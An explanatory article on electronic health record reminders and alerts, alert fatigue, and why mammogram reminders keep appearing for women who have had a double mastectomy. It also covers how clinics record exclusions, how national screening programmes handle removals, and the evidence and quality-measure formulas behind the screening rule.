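# Overriding automated recommendations in electronic health records: alert fatigue and the mammogram reminder after a double mastectomy

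## How health records produce reminders and alerts, and what an override is

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which clinicians keep a patient's record, place orders and receive automated advice. The functions that give advice are called clinical decision support, and they range from a list of tests a patient is due for to a pop-up warning that two drugs interact. Each piece of advice comes from a rule, the stored logic that determines which patients it appears for and when. A rule applies to everyone who fits its conditions, so some of the advice is wrong for individual patients. The standard example is a reminder to book a mammogram for a woman who has had a double mastectomy, the surgical removal of both breasts. An override is a clinician's decision to proceed against the advice, together with the step in the software that records that decision.

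### One rule from start to finish

*Beyond the threshold*, a paper on bringing research evidence into daily practice, divides a rule into a trigger (an event), input data and an intervention (what the software then does). *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes decision support added to a record system for general practitioners. Four events triggered its rules: opening a patient's record, adding a laboratory result, changing a medication and updating the list of diagnoses. Each event sent the patient's recent results, current drugs and diagnoses to a server, which ran the rules on them.

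Elation Health's *[CMS125v14] Breast Cancer Screening*, a help page from a company that sells record software to medical practices, describes a breast screening rule in enough detail to follow. The rule copies a quality measure, a published formula that payers or regulators use to score how often clinicians deliver a recommended service. This measure comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the large public insurance programmes. It gives the percentage of women in an age band who have had a mammogram within 27 months.

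Suppose a woman of 58 visits her doctor in 2026, and the doctor opens a draft of the visit note in Elation Health. The software checks her sex and whether she will be between 42 and 74 at the end of the year, then looks for a mammogram dated 1 October 2024 or later. It searches for codes in laboratory results, bills, diagnoses on the problem list, and the tags that people attach to reports and notes. Information in this form is called structured data. A mammogram that the doctor has mentioned only in a typed sentence would not count until somebody tagged it.

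The reminder starts in the year a woman turns 42, although clinical guidelines recommend starting screening at 40, as Elation Health's page acknowledges. CMS added two years because its scoring formula covers the previous 27 months, and it did not want to mark clinicians down for patients who had only just become eligible. The reminder follows the formula rather than the guidelines, so it does not appear for a woman of 40.

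Exclusions then remove patients to whom the advice does not apply. Elation Health lists a bilateral mastectomy (or a right and a left one at different times), hospice care and palliative care. For patients aged 66 and over, it also lists long-term residence in a nursing home, and frailty combined with advanced illness. In software, an exclusion is a short logical expression. The *dQM QICore Content Implementation Guide*, from the health data standards organisation HL7, expresses the surgical exclusion as either a bilateral mastectomy or both a right and a left mastectomy, each recorded as a diagnosis or a procedure. The expression is true only if someone has entered the relevant codes in the patient's record.

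Another institution may use different criteria. A US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reminder, whose definition WorldVistA has made public, calls for a mammogram every two years between ages 50 and 74. It also excludes women who have had a bilateral mastectomy, but it lets a provider record that screening makes no sense for a patient with another severe illness or an estimated life expectancy under five years. Elation Health's list does not provide for recording that kind of clinical judgement. A reminder can also contain a separate rule for some patients, as in a second VA definition on the WorldVistA site, which makes the mammogram due every year between ages 35 and 69 if a breast tumour is on file.

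If no exclusion applies to the 58-year-old woman, a line saying that breast cancer screening is due appears at the top of the draft note, with two buttons, "Address" and "Dismiss". "Address" opens a short menu where the doctor can enter the details of a past mammogram, order a new one, or document that the patient has had a bilateral mastectomy. Documenting the mastectomy attaches a tag to the note, and the tag removes her from the measure. "Dismiss" only clears the line from the draft.

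### Reminders and alerts

Clicking "Dismiss" doesn't change the underlying data, so the condition that triggered the reminder is still true the next time the software checks it. According to Elation Health's *Clinical Reminders for Clinical Quality Measures*, the same reminder comes back with the patient's next visit note unless someone has met its requirements in the meantime. CureMD's *How to Dismiss an Alert?* describes a system where the user picks a reason for the dismissal, but the alert still returns after a set interval, six months in the company's example.

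A reminder is a standing entry showing that a test or treatment is due, and it stays until someone satisfies or cancels it. An alert is a message triggered by an action or a result, often a pop-up that the user must answer before continuing. For example, a doctor who sees an interaction warning while prescribing a drug either changes the prescription or goes ahead, and either response settles the alert for that order. A user can settle a reminder only by changing the record. Vendors and researchers use the two words loosely. CureMD, for example, calls its recurring entries "clinical alerts".

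Ways of silencing a reminder also differ in who can use them and how many patients they affect. In Elation Health's software, clicking "Dismiss" is quick but works for only one draft, while documenting an exclusion takes longer but lasts for that patient. Each provider can also switch a reminder off in the settings, but this removes it for all of that provider's patients, including those who need the test. Nurses and medical assistants cannot choose individually, because one setting covers all staff in the practice. No one can write their own reminders.

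### From passive display to hard stop

Designers can make an alert easy or hard to override. A passive display, such as a line or an icon, takes the least effort because the clinician may simply not look at it. A pop-up that closes with one click takes more effort, and one that closes only after the user gives a reason takes more still. A hard stop is the most difficult to override. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define it as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or lets the user proceed only if a third party overrides it. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains that this third party may be a pharmacist or a medical specialist whom the doctor has to consult.

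Sources disagree on what to call the alerts in the middle of this range. Powers and colleagues, quoted in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, define a soft stop as one that lets the user continue after entering a reason. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study of administrators and prescribers, defines a hard stop as any alert that requires a response before the prescriber can continue. A pop-up that requires a reason is therefore a soft stop under the first definition and a hard stop under the last, so studies that seem to disagree about whether hard stops work may be using the term differently. The most important distinction in practice is whether clinicians can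 pass the alert on their own, as with a soft stop, or need someone else's permission, as with a hard stop.

The North Carolina study also lists the pre-filled default, which involves no message. The prescription form opens with three, five or seven days of opioids already entered, and a doctor who wants a different amount has to type over it.

Some evidence supports putting everything important in a pop-up. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found support from randomised trials only for alerts that interrupt. Every study of passive alerts in the review reported positive results, but none was a randomised trial, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Clinicians also judge an alert's importance by how hard it is to dismiss. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors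 in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, and one of them reasoned that a truly vital alert would not have a "not now" button. Another thought that having to give a reason at least made people skim the text. Both effects presumably depend on such alerts being rare. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US federal health agency, repeats the advice to interrupt only for severe hazards.

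### Alert fatigue and its two proposed causes

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts caused by receiving many, most of them unhelpful. According to PSNet, most warnings are clinically inconsequential and clinicians should ignore them, but clinicians who ignore warnings all day also start to ignore the few that matter.

Alert fatigue is rarely measured, though almost everyone in the field uses the term. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a criterion for deciding whether alert fatigue was present. Only one review offered one, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Most researchers use the override rate, which is the share of displayed alerts that users do not follow. Ray and colleagues prefer to look for a significant and lasting fall, from an established baseline, in the rate of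 appropriate responses. This measure is better but takes much more work, because someone has to judge which responses were appropriate.

Alert fatigue may come from overload, where clinicians receive too much information at once and lack the time or concentration to pick out what is relevant. It may also come from desensitisation, where they see the same alert too often. Both explanations can be true. *Reducing the Noise from Alerts, Alarms, and Notifications*, from ECRI, a non-profit organisation that studies health care safety, defines alert fatigue in terms of desensitisation, with clinicians becoming less responsive to a particular type of alert as they encounter it repeatedly. A hospital would address overload by removing uninformative alerts and not showing clinicians several at a time, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

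Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to tell the two apart. They studied records from 112 primary care clinicians in a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, which usually popped up when a clinician opened a chart, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted roughly one in five.

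If overload were at work, clinicians should accept a smaller share of reminders as their work became heavier or more complex and as they received more uninformative alerts. The findings supported part of this prediction. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10 percent less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients and visits made no difference.

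To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked whether acceptance of newly introduced reminders peaked early and then fell. Only six reminders had run long enough and had enough users for this analysis. One of them, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, showed the pattern, but probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere rather than because of desensitisation.

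Six reminders are not many, and the result does not rule out the second explanation. The same paper cites an earlier study of alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50 to about 35 percent over 36 weeks. The measure of repeats is also ambiguous. Ancker and colleagues counted repeats as a sign of overload because a second showing seldom tells the clinician anything new, but a clinician who has stopped noticing a message after its fifth appearance would produce the same figures. The link between repeated reminders about the same patient and lower acceptance does seem solid, whatever the mechanism. Clinicians who had overridden the first showing of a repeated reminder overrode later showings 88 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted the first. A reminder that returns with every visit note, after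 the doctor has already rejected it for good reason, is this kind of repeat.

The junior doctors in Newton and colleagues' study described both causes. They minded the volume of alerts mainly when the alerts were repetitive, irrelevant or simultaneous. One doubted that a new colour or typeface would help for long, because people stop looking at that too once they have seen it twenty times in a day.

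### What an override can mean

Clinicians override between half and nearly all alerts, depending on the study. These figures are not error counts, because many overrides are correct decisions based on information that the structured data lack. KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* gives the example of morphine for advanced cancer. The patient may need a dose that would be unsuitable for most people, and a warning that ignores the diagnosis will be wrong every time such a patient needs that dose.

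Other overrides are reflexes, and one doctor whom Newton and colleagues interviewed compared the work to whack-a-mole. But a fast click is poor evidence of inattention, since many of these doctors felt that they recognised familiar alerts at a glance and dismissed them efficiently, without feeling fatigued. A slow response is just as hard to interpret, because it can come from careful thought or from a confusing message.

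Some overrides are mistakes. KFF Health News reports that doctors at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia missed relevant information about how a patient might respond to a drug because it appeared among many superfluous warnings. The patient received the drug and had a potentially lethal reaction, though the hospital caught the error in time. An override made by reflex is not always a mistake. A doctor who dismisses a hundred useless warnings without reading them is right each time, but the habit causes harm when the next warning matters. Because the software logs the same click in every case, someone has to review the charts to tell these overrides apart, which Ancker and colleagues could not do for more than a million alerts.

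A designer who decides how hard an alert is to override is therefore guessing which kind of override will be most common. If overriding is easy, clinicians can dismiss alerts by reflex, but if it is hard, clinicians who are right to override are delayed while their patients may be waiting. The designer must also decide what proof to require. One possible standard is that an override must rest on better evidence than the rule it overrides. That seems reasonable for a doctor who wants to skip a drug warning on a hunch, but it is less clear what it would require of a doctor whose patient can't have a mammogram because both breasts have been removed.

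## The mammogram reminder after a double mastectomy

A woman who had a double mastectomy more than five years ago still sees a reminder about an overdue mammogram every time she opens her patient portal. In *Unwanted Cancer Reminders and Mix-Ups*, written for CURE, a magazine for people with cancer, she says she once tried to have the reminder removed, but no one she spoke with could work out how. The portal also lists her as due for cervical cancer screening, although she no longer has a cervix.

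This is one woman's account, and she names neither the hospital nor the software, so it is impossible to tell what had gone wrong in her record. Other patients tell similar stories. Annis (2016), in *Mammograms*, writes that at an appointment two years after her double mastectomy, her oncologist asked when she had last had a mammogram. She asked why, and he pointed to a prompt on his screen. He agreed when she suggested that the practice change the program, but a few days later she got an email reminder to book a mammogram.

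Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the mammogram reminder appears after a double mastectomy, but one survey gives a rough idea of how many women it could affect. Tiro and colleagues surveyed breast cancer survivors at an academic medical centre in 2011, and 70 of the 452 who replied, about 15 percent, said they had had both breasts removed. Fewer than a third of those invited took part, so the true share may differ, and the survey did not cover reminders. Munson Healthcare's *Using Recommendations for Breast Cancer Screening* (2021), a reference card for staff at a hospital group in Michigan, includes a telephone number to call if the reminder stays on the screen after someone has recorded the surgery, which suggests that this has happened.

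### What the surgery changes

A mammogram is an X-ray of a breast pressed between two plates. Women who have had a complete double mastectomy do not need routine mammograms, so Tiro and colleagues left them out of their analysis. Screening programmes, such as the Maryland Department of Health's, also offer mammograms only to women who have not had a double mastectomy.

A woman who has lost one breast still needs screening of the other. This is common enough that Radiology Coding Alert's *Don't Get Squeezed for Missing This Modifier* advises clinics to bill it with the usual screening code and a modifier for "reduced services". A rule that excluded every woman with a mastectomy on file would therefore stop reminders for women who need the test.

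Whether the mastectomy was complete also matters. Surgeons can rarely remove every trace of breast tissue, and operations that preserve the skin or nipple may leave more of it. Cancer can also come back in the chest wall. Doctors usually watch for this by examining the chest, and they order imaging if they find a lump or the patient reports a symptom. That imaging is diagnostic, meaning that it investigates a particular finding, and a standing reminder to screen does not prompt it. A woman with a good deal of remaining tissue may need her surgeon or oncologist to make an individual plan.

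In England, trans men who have had chest surgery also receive breast screening invitations if they are still registered as female. Under the national programme's *Guidance on opting out (cease) from breast screening* (2024), staff should permanently remove them from screening if they have no breast tissue, once a clinician has confirmed a bilateral mastectomy.

### Why the exclusion fails

The rules in the previous section already exclude women who have had a double mastectomy. So do the versions that insurers and medical groups circulate, such as Arizona Care Network's tip sheet for clinics, *Breast Cancer Screening (BCS-E)* (2026). The exclusion fails when a woman's record lacks the codes that trigger it.

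One common reason is presumably that the surgery took place elsewhere. The hospital that operated has the surgical report and the bill, but a clinic the woman joins years later has only what she or her previous doctor sends. That may be a scanned letter, or her new doctor may just type "bilateral mastectomy 2019" into a visit note. Anyone who opens the note will understand it, but the rule reads only structured data, so it misses the surgery.

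Even inside one health system, clinicians record the same history in different places. In *Identifying Patients with Breast Cancer History Using Epic Electronic Health Record*, Fadem, April-Sanders and colleagues (2025) attempted something simpler than a mastectomy exclusion. They tried to list, for each of 13 primary care practices, every living female patient who had ever had breast cancer. The practices used Epic, the most widely used record software in the United States. The researchers searched for diagnosis codes for invasive cancer and for carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into the surrounding tissue.

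One new provider's list had 8 patients, while that of a doctor who had worked with nearby oncologists for 25 years had 233. Part of the gap exists because established doctors accumulate patients, but staff thought that recording habits also contributed. Two clinicians relied on a mastectomy in the surgical history to show that a patient had had cancer. Others relied only on the problem list, and some used neither. Staff suggested searching for prescriptions of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, to find patients whose diagnosis nobody had coded. Some doctors found patients on their own lists whose cancer they had not known about.

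A rule that checks only the problem list or only the surgical history will miss patients whose doctors use only the other. Fadem and colleagues looked for cancer rather than surgery and did not measure how many women had no code, so their study helps explain the gaps but does not show how many mastectomies are missing. They cite a large 2021 study that compared primary care records with state cancer registries and found that nearly half of the patients in the registries had no cancer documentation in their primary care record.

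Some women's records contain incomplete codes. Wellcare, a US health insurer, publishes the codes that count towards the exclusion. A bill for a single mastectomy counts only if it has a modifier for left or right, and the exclusion then also requires evidence that the other breast was removed. Two bills that don't specify a side could be for two mastectomies or for one that was billed twice. The table lists some typical entries and what a rule can establish from each.

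| Entry in the record | What a rule can conclude |
|---|---|
| Z90.13, absence of both breasts | Both breasts are gone |
| Z90.11 and Z90.12, absence of the right and of the left breast | Both are gone, provided the rule combines the two codes |
| Z90.12 alone | The right breast may still need screening |
| 19303, single mastectomy, with no side given | One breast is gone, but not which one |
| Breast cancer diagnosis with no operation | Nothing about whether she still has breasts |
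| "Double mastectomy" typed in a note | Nothing, because the rule does not read notes |

Rule changes can restart reminders that had stopped. Providers can bill for a double mastectomy using the single-mastectomy code with a modifier meaning "both sides", and Wellcare's list includes that combination. Health Plan of Nevada's *Breast Cancer Screening (BCS-E)* (2025) reports that the combination no longer counts as a required exclusion from 2026. If a clinic copies that change into its own software, a woman whose only record of the surgery is an old bill coded this way could start getting reminders again. Her doctor could prevent this by adding Z90.13 to her problem list.

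If a woman's record lists her breast cancer but not her double mastectomy, she can become due for a mammogram twice as often as someone who has never had cancer. In *VA-WH Mammogram Screening*, the reminder definition of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA, the VA's hospital system), a breast cancer code changes the interval from two years to one for the next five years. The VHA calls this a safety feature, meant to keep such patients from being lost to follow-up, and it makes sense for a woman with a remaining breast.

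Munson Healthcare, by contrast, describes its reminder as intended for women who have had neither breast cancer nor a bilateral mastectomy, so a recorded cancer diagnosis alone may be enough to stop it. A survivor with one remaining breast would then depend on her oncologist or another reminder for her yearly mammogram.

Some messages may not come from the clinic's record. In CURE's *When a Thoughtless Mammogram Reminder Reopened a Deep Cancer Wound* (2025), a woman with metastatic breast cancer (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body) describes a text message that wished her a happy birthday and invited her to book a mammogram. She had never been to the facility it named. She worked out that its owner had bought a centre that once treated her, and she believes the company had records showing her double mastectomy. If the company chose recipients by age and sex alone, correcting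 her chart at the oncology clinic would have made no difference.

### An illustrative clinic

Suppose a group of clinics has 10,000 women of screening age, 150 of whom have had both breasts removed, and 30 percent of those 150 have no code that the rule can use. These numbers are hypothetical. The exclusion fails for 45 women, who get the reminder at every visit until someone fixes their records. If each of them comes in four times a year, that makes 180 wrong reminders a year.

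Overall, the rule handles the mastectomy question correctly for 9,955 of the 10,000 women (99.55 percent), but it fails for nearly one in three of the women the exclusion is meant to cover.

A manager who watched only the override rate would probably not notice the mistaken reminders. If 3,000 of the other women are overdue and clinicians act on one reminder in five, roughly the acceptance rate Ancker and colleagues found, they would override about 2,400 correct reminders. Another 45 justified overrides would barely change the total.

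The figure of 150 may be too high. If 400 (another invented number) of the 10,000 women had had breast cancer, and the share of them with a double mastectomy matched that in Tiro and colleagues' survey, about 62 would have had one, and the rule would fail for about 19 of them. Women who had both breasts removed to prevent cancer would add to that.

Suppose 250 women in the group have lost one breast. If a manager tried to fix the problem by excluding every woman with any mastectomy code, all 250 would stop getting reminders for the other breast. The change also wouldn't help those of the 45 who have no mastectomy code. Someone has to add a new entry to their charts, one patient at a time.

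### Taking the reminder off one patient's chart

Munson Healthcare, which uses Cerner record software, sets out the steps for recording a mastectomy in its *Breast Cancer Screening Recommendation Workflow for Providers and Clinical Staff* (2023). A staff member opens the reminder's "Actions" menu, picks the operation the patient had, and enters its date. In the physician field, they replace their own name with the surgeon's, or leave the field blank if they don't know who operated. After they save, the operation appears in the patient's procedure history. If surgeons removed the breasts on different dates, the staff member repeats these steps for the other side.

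Staff enter the diagnosis code separately. In the problem list, they mark the entry as both a problem for this visit and a chronic one, then add Z90.13. For separate operations, they add Z90.11 and Z90.12 instead. The software should then cancel the reminder automatically. If the operations are already on file and the reminder is still there, staff are to call the informatics team, which maintains the record software.

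Much of this does not need a doctor. Clinical staff such as nurses can add the diagnosis code the first time, but providers (doctors and others who treat patients independently) have to add it again at later annual visits. Munson Healthcare doesn't explain why. Perhaps the repetition helps insurers, who may see only a given year's bills.

The same menu has a shorter option, "Cancel Permanently". According to Munson Healthcare's *Recommendations Component for Providers and Clinical Staff* (2023), only providers should use it, and only for something the patient will never need again. Nobody can restore the reminder afterwards, even by hand. Munson Healthcare's breast screening instructions tell staff not to use this button, even though a double mastectomy seems to meet the condition for using it.

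Northern Light Health, a Maine hospital group that also uses Cerner software, gives the opposite advice. Its *Stupid Cerner Tricks*, an informal guide written after a December 2019 update, warns that permanent cancellation cannot be undone and gives a mammogram reminder after a double mastectomy as its example of when to use it. A later guide, *Recommendations Component* (2025), still lists the button as available only to providers.

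Northern Light Health's method, cancelling the reminder, is faster, and a busy doctor with the patient in the room might reasonably prefer it. Munson Healthcare's method, entering the operation in the record, seems better for the patient in the long run because other rules, reports and clinicians can then use that information. Cancelling the reminder may leave the rest of the record as incomplete as before.

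A wrong entry is also easier to undo than a wrongly cancelled reminder. If a doctor cancels the reminder in the wrong patient's chart, or for a woman who still has one breast, nobody at either hospital group can restore it. The woman whose portal still lists a mammogram also tells CURE that an oncologist once confused her with another patient and discussed bone cancer on a scan she had not yet had. She says she still encounters incorrect records from one appointment to the next.

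The other buttons on Munson Healthcare's menu are worse choices for this patient. "Postponed" would only delay the reminder, and "Refused" would record that she had declined a test she cannot have.

The VHA's reminder has similar options, with different durations. Staff can record a bilateral mastectomy with a dedicated entry, even if no surgical code is on file, which removes the patient from the group the reminder applies to. Ordering a mammogram, deferring it or recording that the patient declined stops the reminder for 90 days. The entry for severe illness or short life expectancy lasts five years. An older entry for limited life expectancy lasts only six months, so that screening falls due again if the patient lives longer than expected or the diagnosis was wrong. The VHA's description gives no expiry for the mastectomy entry, which is sensible because the surgery is permanent.

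The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA-WH Mammogram Screening Reminder Update* (2021) later changed the reminder so that it becomes due again if a patient has a mammogram after someone marks screening as unnecessary. This is reasonable, since a new mammogram suggests that a clinician has reconsidered or that the entry was a mistake.

For a woman who has had a double mastectomy, the update's effect probably depends on which entry her clinician chose. The mastectomy entry works separately, by removing her from the group the reminder covers, and the VA's summary of the update mentions no change to it. If the clinician chose the general "not indicated" entry instead, an image taken to investigate a lump in the remaining tissue might count as a mammogram and bring the reminder back. Another patient's mammogram filed in her chart by mistake could do the same.

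Some VA sites misunderstood a menu option for changing how often a patient needs screening and used it in addition to other options, so the 2021 update moved it. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA-SMART Dialog and Mammogram Reminder Update* (2022) then fixed deferrals that had not worked properly when a patient had an individual due date. It also added text explaining why the reminder is off for a particular patient. This may help the next clinician, who would otherwise see only that the reminder is missing and might switch it back on.

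### National programmes that send invitations

England's screening programme uses a national list to invite eligible women every 36 months. Removing a woman from that list requires far more than Munson Healthcare's menu does. The screening service needs a discharge summary or a pathology report (the laboratory's account of the removed tissue), which a medical professional checks. NHS England's *Form B* (2022) has a space for the report's number, and a consultant breast radiologist, consultant radiographer, breast surgeon or breast clinician must sign it. Staff scan the form into the national system and write to the woman and her general practitioner to confirm.

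This takes longer, but it deals with surgery done elsewhere. *Breast screening pathway requirements* requires services to upload the evidence so that it remains available if the woman moves to another area. Services can do this for any woman aged 18 or over, so someone who has a preventive double mastectomy at 30 can come off the list long before her first invitation.

The programme also checks for women wrongly removed from the invitation list. Services audit removals every year and put back any woman whose removal they can't verify. According to the guidance, a woman removed without proper documents could miss an invitation she needs, which could amount to a serious screening incident. For the same reason, services in England must keep inviting women who are being treated for breast cancer, even when staff know about the treatment, so some unwelcome letters are sent deliberately.

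Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, removes women who have had a bilateral mastectomy, or breast cancer in the previous ten years, from its screening list before the letters go out. *Flemish breast cancer screening programme* explains that the programme does this twice a year, using national identification numbers to match its list of women aged 50 to 69 against a cancer registry. The women do not have to request removal or prove their medical history. An American clinic would find this hard to copy because the United States has no single patient number that links every hospital's records.

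### What the reminder does to patients and staff

The best-documented harm is distress, and the evidence for it comes from patients' own accounts. The woman who got the birthday text had her double mastectomy a few days after turning 40, and in CURE she calls such reminders "painfully triggering". Annis was sitting in front of her oncologist without prostheses when he asked about her mammogram, and she wondered whether he had read her chart. He apologised, but the email a few days later left her exasperated again. People who aren't bothered by a wrong reminder are less likely to write an article about it, so these accounts cannot show how many women react this way.

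Patients in these accounts also wasted effort. One woman asked for help without success, and another had to trace a company she had never dealt with before she could complain. CURE's *How Mammogram Reminders Can Be More Thoughtful Following Breast Cancer* (2025) describes a better outcome. A survivor who still has mammograms received a portal message urging her to book one, although she had had one in December and had already scheduled the next. She wrote back that the system needed fixing and received a short reply saying it had been fixed. Her case was easier because the evidence was already in the portal and the message invited replies.

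Loss of trust is also documented, and in at least one case it affected later care. The company that sent the birthday text also bought the imaging centre where the same woman had gone for 11 years for scans to monitor her cancer. She looked for another centre nearby, but the company owned all the ones she found. She went ahead with the scans, which showed no active disease, but the text had made an already frightening appointment worse. Annis instead decided to ignore the notices, which spares her annoyance but means she might also ignore a message about something she does need.

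The reminders may also lead to wasted orders and staff calls, but this is an inference. None of these women reports that anyone booked her a mammogram, and none turned up for one. At Munson Healthcare, however, clinical staff can place an order from a reminder and send it to a provider to sign. A medical assistant working through a list of overdue patients could do that without seeing the woman, and someone might then call her to arrange a date. Most such orders would presumably go no further once she answered the phone, but the call would still take a few minutes of staff time and put her through another conversation that she should not have had to have.

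This reminder's effect on clinicians' attention is also an inference. A wrong mammogram reminder gives clinicians good reason to keep overriding it, as the clinicians Ancker and colleagues studied did with repeated reminders, but nobody has shown that this habit makes them miss a correct reminder for another woman.

No one in these accounts suffered a physical injury from the reminder. Silencing it for a woman who still has a breast would be more dangerous, because a cancer could then grow for longer before anyone found it. That harm is also inferred, but it is the one the English programme guards against with its signatures and audits.

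## What proof an exemption needs, and what evidence supports the screening rule

England's screening programme requires a surgical document and a specialist's signature before it stops inviting a woman for mammograms. In an American clinic, a code that a nurse picks from a menu may be enough. Both are ways of proving an exemption, which means showing that a rule's exclusion applies to a particular patient. The standard suggested earlier would also require an override to rest on better evidence than the rule it overrides. Whether an override must meet that standard depends on what evidence supports the mammogram rule and on what "better" means.

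### The evidence for screening

The American reminder is based on advice from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that advises on preventive care for people without symptoms. USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) recommends a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74. The panel gave the recommendation a B grade, the second highest, and concluded with "moderate certainty" that screening has a moderate net benefit, meaning the benefit minus harms such as false alarms.

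The evidence that mammograms prevent deaths comes from randomised trials that began enrolling women more than 30 years ago. No newer study has an unscreened comparison group, so the panel relied on a pooled analysis from its 2016 review. The table gives the results as relative risks. A relative risk of 0.86 means women in the screening group were 14 percent less likely to die of breast cancer than women in the comparison group. If the confidence interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect.

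| Age | Trials | Relative risk of dying of breast cancer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 to 49 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.75 to 1.02 |
| 50 to 59 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 60 to 69 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| 70 to 74 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.51 to 1.28 |

The benefit of screening is clearest for women in their sixties. An updated analysis of three Swedish trials found a 15 percent reduction in breast cancer deaths across ages 40 to 74. None of the trials found a difference in deaths from all causes, perhaps because breast cancer causes too small a share of deaths for a trial of that size to detect one.

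In 2016 the panel recommended routine screening only from age 50 and left younger women to decide individually. In 2024 it lowered the age to 40, citing a rise in breast cancer among women in their forties, which averaged 2 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, and computer simulations by six research teams. It had no new trial comparing screening with no screening. The teams estimated that starting at 40 rather than 50 would prevent 1.3 more breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women, for a total of about 8 over a lifetime of screening.

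Starting at 40 would also produce about 60 percent more false positives (abnormal results in women who do not have cancer), for a total of 1,376 per 1,000 women. About 14 of the 1,000 would be treated for a cancer that would never have caused them problems, although the models' estimates ranged from 4 to 37.

Simulations estimate a larger benefit from screening than the trials found. Physician's Weekly's *USPSTF recommends breast cancer screening for women aged 40 to 75 years* reports an estimate of 30 percent fewer breast cancer deaths with modern equipment, twice the Swedish figure. Part of the gap is presumably because the simulations assume that women attend every appointment, which real women do not. USPSTF says it uses models only to supplement trials that have already shown a benefit. That is a fair defence of screening in general, but the case for reminding a woman of 42 is still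 weaker than for a woman of 62, even though both get the same reminder.

### Women the recommendation does not cover

The trials cannot show that a mammogram helps a woman who has no breasts. USPSTF's summary reports results by age, not by surgical history, so a few women without breasts may have taken part. Any who did could not have benefited and would only have diluted the measured effect.

Most women who have had a double mastectomy also fall outside the recommendation because it covers only women at average risk. USPSTF states that it does not apply to anyone who has had breast cancer or who has a variant in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene, which greatly raises the risk. These are the usual reasons for removing both breasts.

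CMS125, the federal quality measure that Elation Health's reminder copies, cites the Task Force as its basis but drops those limits, with no exclusion for previous breast cancer or a BRCA variant. This does little harm to women with these histories who still have breasts, because they generally do need imaging, although the evidence for that comes from other sources. It is more harmful for a woman who lost both breasts to cancer. The recommendation stopped applying to her as soon as she had cancer, but the measure excludes her only if someone has coded the surgery.

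The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit, maintains the measure. An older version, *Breast Cancer Screening*, carries a notice that the measure is not a clinical guideline, sets no standard of care and has not been tested for every possible use. Telling a doctor what to do for an individual patient is arguably one of the untested uses.

### What a reminder adds to a mammogram

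The rule produces a reminder, and the evidence for reminders is more limited than the evidence for screening, which the trials tested. *Population-Based Breast Cancer Screening in a Primary Care Network* (Atlas and colleagues, 2012) compared 12 primary care practices in Massachusetts. All 12 already had reminders that appeared at visits. Six also got a system that listed overdue women, sent letters to those their doctors selected, and gave staff a list of people to phone. The researchers excluded women who had had a double mastectomy.

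Among women already overdue when the study began, 51.7 percent in the practices with the new system had a mammogram within three years, compared with 45.8 percent in the other practices. Cancer detection rates were similar (8.7 and 8.1 per 1,000 women), and the study was too small to show any effect on deaths. Doctors took 550 women off the contact list, 312 of whom had already had a mammogram at an outside facility, another example of a record missing care given elsewhere.

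On-screen alerts may have even less effect. In *Physician ordering patterns for routine mammogram screening*, Gowda studied an alert that UCLA's primary care clinics introduced in June 2019. The odds that a doctor would order a mammogram rose by about 7 percent, but the number of women who completed one did not change significantly.

### How the measure scores a clinic

The score, a percentage, comes from a simple formula:

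score = numerator ÷ (denominator − exclusions)

The denominator is every woman aged 42 to 74 at the end of the year who had a visit during that year. The numerator is the number of non-excluded women who had a mammogram in the qualifying period. The eCQI Resource Center's *CMS125 v14.0.000 eCQM Flow* (2025), from the US government's site for electronic quality measures, gives the example of a clinic with 100 women, 20 exclusions and 40 mammograms, which scores 40 ÷ 80, or 50 percent. If 5 of the 20 excluded women had no code for their double mastectomies, they would count as women the clinic had failed to screen, and the score would drop to 40 ÷ 85, or 47 percent.

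Some quality measures also allow exceptions, which let a clinician record why a particular patient should not have the service. The eCQI Resource Center's *Breast Cancer Screening* lists no exceptions in any version of CMS125 from 2023 to 2026. A doctor's judgement that a frail woman of 64 would gain nothing from a mammogram therefore does not affect the score, unless she is also in hospice or palliative care. *From exception to insight*, a study of a national quality programme where managers can appeal individual cases, warns that rigid indicators can make appropriate care look like poor performance.

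HEDIS, a set of measures that NCQA publishes for rating health plans, includes a version of the measure with nearly the same formula and mastectomy exclusion. As Health Plan of Nevada explains, HEDIS also excludes people who have had gender-affirming chest surgery and have a diagnosis of gender dysphoria, a group that CMS125 does not list. A woman who refuses a mammogram stays in the HEDIS measure and counts against the score.

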